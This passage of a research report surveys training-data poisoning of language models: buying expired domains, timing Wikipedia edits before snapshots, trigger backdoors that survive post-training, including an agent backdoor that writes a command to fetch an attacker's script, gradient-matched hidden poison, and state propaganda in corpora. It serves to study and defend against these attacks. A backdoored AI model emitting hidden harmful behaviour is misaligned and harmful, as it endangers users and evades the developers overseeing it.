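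Poisoned images affect only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. A laboratory that saved its own copy in 2021 would be safe. To find out how many people still download from the links, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing. They counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned, including at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month.

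To check whether anyone had already done this, they also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M, a Google dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain. A domain speculator owned it and returned an advertisement to every request. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less conclusive. About 183 million of its images, nearly half the dataset, had changed by August 2022, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved. Websites often resize, replace and remove pictures, which would make a real attack harder to notice.

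### Why hashes remain optional

The curator can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. The download program computes the hash again and discards the image if the two don't match. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which describes a dataset of photographs of dog droppings, explains the advantage of identifying files this way: any change to a file, however small, changes its identifier. (A hash can't reveal that an image was already poisoned when the curator first saved it.)

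Requiring an exact match also rejects images that changed for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Strict checking would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, nearly all of them probably harmless, and left a third of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes such as resizing, would keep more images, but it offers little protection because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

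Adoption has been partial. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, began publishing hashes of their images. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check them. Checking is still optional, and the older datasets suggest that many people won't do it. PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three more large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

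The reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. The reviewers were right that the checks aren't new, but a user who applies them loses two-thirds of a dataset like CC3M. This loss explains their slow adoption better than ignorance does.

Developers still download datasets from lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes collecting 100,000 images this way from Incidents1M, a dataset of photographs of disasters and accidents. Its download program checks that each file is complete and isn't actually an error page. If a domain's new owner replaced the original image with a different, complete one, it would pass both checks.

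A dataset publisher can also avoid the problem by storing the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that does this, partly because other people can change what a link returns. Storing the images also saves the original sites, often run by public institutions, the cost of serving them repeatedly. This is easier with public domain images because copyright doesn't restrict copying them. Carlini and colleagues considered storing the images unrealistic for most large datasets because of cost, privacy and copyright.

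### Edits timed before a Wikipedia snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, which asks developers to download snapshots, or complete copies of its articles, instead of copying the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a false sentence added at a random moment will probably be gone before the snapshot program reaches the article. If it is still there, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the website ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues named this frontrunning poisoning, because the attacker edits the article just before it is copied.

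The attack depends on knowing when the program will reach a given article. In 2022, Wikipedia started a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published live progress reports. Several copies of the program worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in a fixed order, and the whole job took nearly a day. The pace hardly changed between snapshots, so an article reached nine hours into one snapshot would be reached about nine hours into the next.

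Carlini and colleagues could predict when a Wikipedia snapshot would capture an article to within about 30 minutes in most cases. Uncertainty about the true capture times added up to about another 30 minutes, so they assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour. They also examined 18 months of edits to see how long volunteers took to undo bad ones. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

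An attacker can fail by editing too late, after the program has copied the article, or too early, so that a volunteer undoes the edit first. The researchers estimated the share of edits that avoid both as

the average over all articles of (1 − L) × (1 − R)

where L is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise, and R is the probability that someone reverts it before the snapshot. They tried different amounts of lead time, and the best gave 6.5%. In other words, if someone made one well-timed edit to every article, about 6.5% of articles would carry the false text into the snapshot.

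This estimate is conservative about timing but otherwise too favorable to the attacker, because it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on abusive addresses. If 6.5% of edits reach a snapshot, getting 250 poisoned articles into it would take about 3,800 edits within a day, and Wikipedia's administrators would probably notice. An attacker targeting a few obscure articles has a better chance and can try again at the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so they don't know how quickly volunteers would react.

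Other languages may be at greater risk. The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other editions and found 22 easier to poison than the English one. The share of articles exposed ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so attackers can more easily predict when an article will be copied. Wikipedia also tends to make up more of the training data in other languages. In Olmo 3's mostly English corpus, 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up only about 0.004% of documents.

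### Delaying or shuffling the snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole job. If volunteers take a time Δ to find vandalism and the snapshot takes a time T, the share of articles this protects is

1 − Δ/T

With an average Δ of 2.5 hours and T of 24 hours, that is about 90%. The protection is weaker if the attacker has many accounts and keeps restoring the false text.

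The more thorough option is to hold each snapshot for a day before release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the share of vandalism left in a snapshot from 50% to 10%. The snapshot would be slightly older, and the process would need some extra software. Neither method would catch a subtle falsehood that editors don't recognise, and an attacker could pick articles that few people watch.

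The researchers told Wikipedia about the vulnerability before publishing, and Wikipedia acknowledged it. Wikipedia has since changed its snapshots, apparently for unrelated reasons. In January 2026 it stopped making the mid-month snapshot, which halves an attacker's opportunities, and began publishing a second set of files from a new system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The foundation recommended the new files because they are more stable. At least one regular user complained that the sudden end of the mid-month snapshot had broken their software.

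The new system builds its files from a central table of page contents, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. The old method of predicting when an article will be copied may not work on it, but a false edit could still enter if the system copies the table before a volunteer removes the edit. The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs people to the new files and marks the old ones as deprecated. But the foundation's engineers said in the January discussion that they had no plan to remove the old system's file of current articles, which is probably the most useful file for training a language model. If the old system still copies articles in a fixed order, an attacker can still predict when an article will be copied, though only once a month.

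## How much can planted web text change the finished model?

The effect of planted text depends on how much of it enters the training data, what behaviour it teaches, and how much of that behaviour survives post-training. Several groups have measured this by poisoning their own data and training models on it, mostly from scratch. Their models are small, from 65 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because each test requires paying for another training run.

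### 250 documents and a gibberish backdoor

The estimate that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

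The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. If adding the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The researchers trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

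The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it with poisoned data. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5% of examples, the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

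### What survives post-training

Those tests measured the models before they were trained as assistants. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 further examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This test favours the defender, because the extra examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may have no examples that oppose it. But safety training discourages harmful answers in general, so it might similarly weaken a backdoor that produces them.

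Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already followed poison through a fuller version of post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then trained the models on example conversations and on preference data, all of it clean. They planted four behaviours in separate models:

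- Gibberish after a trigger survived best. Some models produced it for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, while prompts without the trigger got normal answers.
- Repeating the prompt after a trigger, which could expose a company's private instructions, also survived. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
- A preference for one product over another, or for a false fact over a true one, survived as well. It needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.
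- Obeying harmful requests after a trigger didn't measurably survive.

The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent instead of harmful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on about 5% of the data a full run would use, weren't capable enough to learn the more complicated pattern.

In tests of smaller doses, the gibberish poison clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens (1 million), but not at 0.0001%. The other three behaviours weren't tested below 0.1%.

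Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison more than 0.1% of a model's training data by poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the data for an earlier Olmo model. That argument doesn't work for Olmo 3, which gets only 0.04% of its pretraining tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

### A preference that mostly disappears

Graf and colleagues tested whether text in the style of web comments could make a model favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. For each pair of companies, they planted 40 short questions and answers, repeating this text until it made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

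The test compared two sentences that were identical except for swapped company names. A score of 100% meant that the model always assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version, and an unbiased model should score about 50%. With a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 71.5%, which was 19.0 percentage points higher than the clean model's 52.5%. After fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points.

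The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift through fine-tuning and the largest about 14%. Most real comments don't have labels marking the question and the answer, and planted text without them was even less effective. It shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points, but after fine-tuning the poisoned model scored 0.3 points below the clean one. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise.

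The amounts of planted text were also very large. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.1% share was 52 million tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is roughly a million comments, with each of the 40 texts appearing about 26,000 times. Only about 4% of posted comments survive text extraction and filtering, so an attacker would have to post at least 26 million. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the attacker would have to post at least 260,000. The shift at that rate was 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after. A campaign of that size looks feasible, but there is little reason from this experiment to think it would change what the finished chatbot recommends.

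### A backdoor that runs commands

A model that works as an agent can do more damage than a chatbot. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents that write commands for a computer's command line. They wanted a trigger to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's address. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model again.

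The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of those tokens, which is 100 million tokens or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. Post-training used no poisoned data and had three stages: written examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for example on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in the user's own request without any action by the attacker. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt. Their usual success rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 runs contained the malicious command, but they also reported the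 share of all runs that did.

| Model size | Ordinary path, 32 tries | Ordinary path, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages of three training runs after all post-training. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

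1 − (1 − p)^32

A backdoor that works on only 0.7% of single tries has a 20% chance of working at least once in 32, so the 32-try rate can make a very weak backdoor look substantial. That rate makes sense for an attacker who expects many users to meet the trigger. For one user making one request, the single-try rate is what matters, and it is still about half at 4 billion parameters.

Results varied a lot between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-try success rate for the ordinary path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, although the runs used the same recipe. The 4-billion-parameter runs were closer together, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

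An attack counted as successful if the agent wrote the command, even if no computer ran it. Isolating the agent's environment, or having the agent ask permission before running a download, could still prevent the damage. Hu and colleagues consider such safeguards more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data.

The two triggers also came with different tasks. The rare string appeared beside unrelated jobs, such as checking log files, and the researchers had removed tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The ordinary path appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading a script is natural. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never wrote the command in response to log-file tasks and similar prompts. The researchers don't report the same check for setup requests with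 an unrelated path, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the path itself.

### Why one effect fades with size and the other grows

The two experiments with opposite trends differ in almost every respect.

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 billion to 4 billion |
| Behaviour | Favours one company | Writes one fixed command |
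| Trigger | None | A file path or rare string |
| Planted text | Short questions and answers | Mostly documents that state a rule |
| Poison at the 0.1% rate | 2.6 million tokens for the smallest model, 52 million for the largest | 100 million tokens at every size |
| Measure | Which of two sentences the model finds likelier | Whether the command appears in 1 or 32 tries |
| Post-training | Chat and safety examples | Examples, preferences and reinforcement learning |

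Some of these differences don't explain the opposite trends. Measuring success over 32 tries exaggerates how well the agent backdoor works in small models, but the single-try rate also rises with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. The dose doesn't explain them either, because the largest model in the company-preference test got 20 times as much poison as the smallest and still kept less of the effect. More post-training doesn't always remove more poison, since the agents went through more stages and kept their backdoor.

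The trigger is a more likely reason. A backdoor affects only a narrow situation that clean post-training examples probably never include, so training on those examples does little to remove it. A preference between two companies can be weakened by everything else the model has learned about them and about answering questions fairly. Larger models may also learn more from fine-tuning, which would weaken a planted preference, and may be better at remembering a rare rule and turning it into a working command, which would strengthen the backdoor. Neither group tested these explanations directly.

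The form of the planted text also matters. Hu and colleagues compared documents that state the rule in ordinary prose with documents that show an assistant following it in a conversation. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate for the ordinary path was 92.7% with the statements and 3.2% with the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule as a fact from the statements, whereas the conversations teach a style of reply that post-training easily replaces. The planted questions and answers about companies were closer in form to the conversations.

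Part of the drop in the company-preference test may come from a change in the test's format. Before fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues tested each model in the same question-and-answer format as its poison. Afterwards they used the chat format, which the poison had never contained. The model may have kept some of the preference without showing it in the new format. Users talk to the model in the chat format, so they see the same drop either way.

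Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size, so preferences don't always fade as models grow. Researchers could test the effect of size directly by planting a company preference and a command backdoor in the same series of models, then giving them all the same post-training. Until someone does this, existing trends aren't a safe basis for predicting how either would fare in much larger models.

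### Number of documents or share of the corpus?

Souly and colleagues argue that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. Before their work on 250 documents, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed a certain share of the training data, which would make large models safer because their corpora are larger. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would need 5.9 billion of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 30 million documents of 200 tokens each. If Souly and colleagues are right, a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant text without making them plant more of it.

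The model-size experiment alone can't show whether more clean data weakens the poison, because larger models also learn more from each example, which might cancel out the dilution. The researchers therefore also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of data. The same number of poisoned documents still worked about equally well.

They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned ones were enough for a success rate above 80%. They fitted this formula to the results:

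attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. The formula gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples for 80% success, which is too low, perhaps because its constants are rounded. But in both the formula and the data, the number needed grows very slowly as the dataset grows.

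The company-preference results offer another test, although Graf and colleagues didn't design them for it. In the table, a small and a large model were trained on nearly the same number of poisoned tokens, even though the poison rate was ten times higher for the small one.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Share of tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
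| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before fine-tuning, the change in the model's behaviour depends much more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data. This supports the argument for counting poisoned tokens, and extends it to a behaviour very different from producing gibberish. After fine-tuning, however, the same amount of poison has a much smaller effect on the larger model than on the smaller one. A rule based on the count can therefore work for a freshly pretrained model but fail for the finished assistant.

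Planting 250 documents doesn't work for every behaviour either. Hu and colleagues tried it in five runs, with models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and the command backdoor had a success rate of 0.0% every time. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of single tries. These were single training runs with few successes, so they show that a weak backdoor can survive but not how strong it typically is.

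With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the 32-try success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. The rates should have been similar if the number of documents alone decided the outcome, and highest for the largest model if larger models were always more vulnerable. The differences are most likely noise, since repeated runs of the same recipe also varied widely, and three single runs are too few to support either theory.

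The figure of 250 documents is harder to apply to web comments, which are shorter than the documents tested. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the agent documents about 200, so 250 of each contain 420,000 and about 50,000 tokens. A 37-word comment has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 12,500. Matching the gibberish experiment's token count would take about 8,400 comments, more than 30 times the effort estimated earlier for a comment campaign. The attacker might not need that many, because Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate training steps containing poison also matters. If so, short documents could work better than their token count suggests.

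For a given simple behaviour, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs doesn't seem to rise much when developers add more clean pretraining data. That number depends on the behaviour and on how much of it post-training removes, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that 250 documents are enough.

### Poison that never contains the planted behaviour

In all of these experiments, a defender who knew what to look for could have found the planted behaviour in the training data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that this isn't always possible, by making models learn a secret reply to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training text.

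Training on any piece of text moves a model's parameters slightly in some direction, called the gradient. The researchers first calculated the direction that training on the secret prompt and reply would produce. They then searched for other text that would push the model in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(g_secret, g_poison)

where the two g's are the gradients from the secret and from the planted text. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

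The planted text made up less than 0.005% of tokens. The researchers trained new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the poisoned data, then checked whether each token of the secret reply was among the model's 20 most likely tokens. For a clean model, a random token has about a 0.04% chance of being on that list. For the largest model, the probability of matching the secret reply so well by accident was below 1 in 10^55. This is overwhelming evidence that the planted text had an effect, though a token can be among the 20 most likely without appearing in the model's actual reply.

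Bouaziz and colleagues meant this mainly as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone had trained on their data. An attacker could use the same method to hide a harmful behaviour from anyone searching the corpus for it. At present it would be hard to use on the open web, because the planted text looks like scrambled words and a standard quality classifier rated every sample low quality. The attacker also has to know how the target model splits text into tokens and first train a similar model to calculate the gradients. Whether the secret survives post-training is still unknown.

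### Nobody has shown this in a frontier model

None of these experiments involved pretraining a model with more than 13 billion parameters or on more than 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is about 23 times larger than 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues tested a range from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, about a 22-fold increase, so applying their 250-document result to Olmo 3 means extrapolating by about the same factor again.

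The evidence on finished models covers even smaller sizes. The 13-billion-parameter models never went through post-training, and the largest agents had 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success was still rising at the largest size they tested, but they acknowledge that they can't confirm this. They also don't know how poison would fare in midtraining, or whether planted text could teach an agent to adapt its attack to each computer or hide a different flaw in each program it writes. Every successful command backdoor in their tests reproduced one fixed command.

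Large developers could answer some of these questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work in the finished model. A developer could do this during a run it was already paying for, and would learn how well its post-training removes poison.

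## Have governments already shaped models through what they publish?

Governments publish far more text than any researcher would plant in an experiment, and some of it ends up in training data. The two best-documented cases are Chinese state media and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Chinese state media has probably made commercial models more favourable to China's government, at least when people ask in Chinese. Chatbots have also repeated the Pravda network's claims, but most of the evidence suggests the claims came from live web search, not training.

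### Chinese state text in a web corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how state media affects models. The researchers first collected text that the Chinese state had written or selected, which they call state-coordinated media. It included 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

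In the first study, they looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset made from Common Crawl. They split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences two documents shared. If no sequence repeats within a document, the score is

shared sequences / √(sequences in the first document × sequences in the second)

A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. An article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would need to share at least 120 of them to match, which is hard to explain by chance.

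Of about 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Matching documents outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia's site by 41 to 1. In a fairer comparison that also counted Wikipedia's wording on other sites, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on the other 88%.

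### Memorised phrases

Developers of commercial chatbots don't publish their training data, so the second study tested indirectly whether it includes state media. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed the second half almost exactly for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. So the models have probably trained on state-coordinated text, though the test can't show which website it came from or whether it affected their answers about China.

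### Adding state text to a model

The third study provides the main causal evidence because only it changed a model's training data and measured the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter Meta model whose training data included very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 more documents. One copy got government-scripted news, another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and the last got ordinary Chinese web text. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the original model's answer.

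After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than before almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text raised the share, but scripted news raised it most. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

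This shows that state-scripted news can make a model more favourable to the government, but the effect in a commercial model could be much smaller. The extra training used only the chosen text, whereas just 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched. It also came at the end of training, and models tend to retain recent material better. The slant survived instruction fine-tuning, but commercial models go through much more post-training.

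### The same question in two languages

A model draws more on its Chinese training text when someone asks in Chinese, so if state media has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated each pair into a single language to hide which language the question had been asked in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

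The researchers then had language models judge the answers of four chatbots. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable in 72.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, most of them from WildChat.

These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. Chinese speakers may write more positively about China for reasons unrelated to state media. Developers may also put less effort into post-training in Chinese.

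### The 37-country comparison

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. They used the World Press Freedom Index to measure media control. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the country's government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two were about equally favourable or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

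This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways, including wealth and how much people there publish online. But the researchers ruled out some other explanations. The pattern held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it appeared only for questions about the country itself.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of their results. They make a good case for China, where they found the text in a corpus, found signs of it in commercial models and tested its effect in an open one. For the other 37 countries, they have only the correlation.

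### The check on newer models

The original audits covered models released by mid-2024. Messing, a co-author, later reported that the main findings held for newer models. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. Every newer model was also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

Messing also reports much higher memorisation rates for newer models, but part of the increase may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the researchers told them to continue the text without commenting on it. The researchers also accepted a match anywhere in the output, so longer answers had more chances to match. Comparing phrases within the same model avoids this problem,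 and the newer models still completed state media phrases at least as often as general web text.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine newer models in both languages. Its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so web text alone may not explain the slant. DeepSeek also refused 33.6% of the questions in the cross-country test, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5, according to the project's *Cross-National Audit*. The researchers excluded refusals this time, so they compared DeepSeek with the others on fewer questions.

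### The scale of the Pravda network

The Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. It now puts the number at more than 200 in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

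That estimate comes from the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that also introduced the term "LLM grooming". In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group defines the term as mass-producing and duplicating false stories online to manipulate what language models write. The definition covers both training data and pages that a chatbot finds through live search, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

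### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The best evidence on training data comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It reports that Common Crawl's archive held only 37 articles from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap makes its pages easy to find, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl had also begun to give the domain a higher priority.

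If 10% of those pages survived a developer's filters, 4,000 would enter the corpus, or about 0.00004% of the documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. They could still affect a model's answers on a subject that few others write about, such as alleged American bioweapons laboratories in Armenia. But DFRLab's prediction that they "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers is more certain than its evidence supports.

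DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from these pages. Its test model, the largest version of Llama 3.1, had training data only through December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article about "biolabs" in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times.

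The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also failed for the news sites of Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, whose articles load through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. So propaganda can be on the web, and even in Common Crawl, without leaving a detectable trace in a model. Where DFRLab did find a trace, it showed only that the model could recite an article, which doesn't mean a finished chatbot would present the article's claims as true.

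The Pravda network's claims may also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. About half were in the Russian edition and 30% in the Ukrainian one. Even if a developer blocked the network's sites, its training data could still include their claims from Wikipedia articles that cite them.

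### Where NewsGuard's 33% comes from

NewsGuard's March 2025 report became well known for finding that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 claims, with three prompts for each claim. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally, another assumed it was true, and the third was written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's analysts classed 33.55% of the 450 answers as misinformation, meaning that they repeated the claim as fact or with only a caveat urging caution. They classed another 48.22% as debunking the claim and 18.22% as giving no answer.

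This was a stress test, so the 33% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a much lower figure.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each raised in three ways | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
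| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard. Three others were about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five were about details that appeared only in the network's own stories. The chatbots linked to the network in 34 answers: 20 to the questions about obscure details, 14 to NewsGuard's questions, and none to the questions about well-known claims. The researchers concluded that chatbots mostly cite the network when they search for something that reliable outlets haven't covered, a gap known as a data void.

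The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, no chatbot cited the Pravda network. They also ran their test several weeks after NewsGuard publicly debunked the claim, so the chatbots may have had better pages to find.

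### NewsGuard's side

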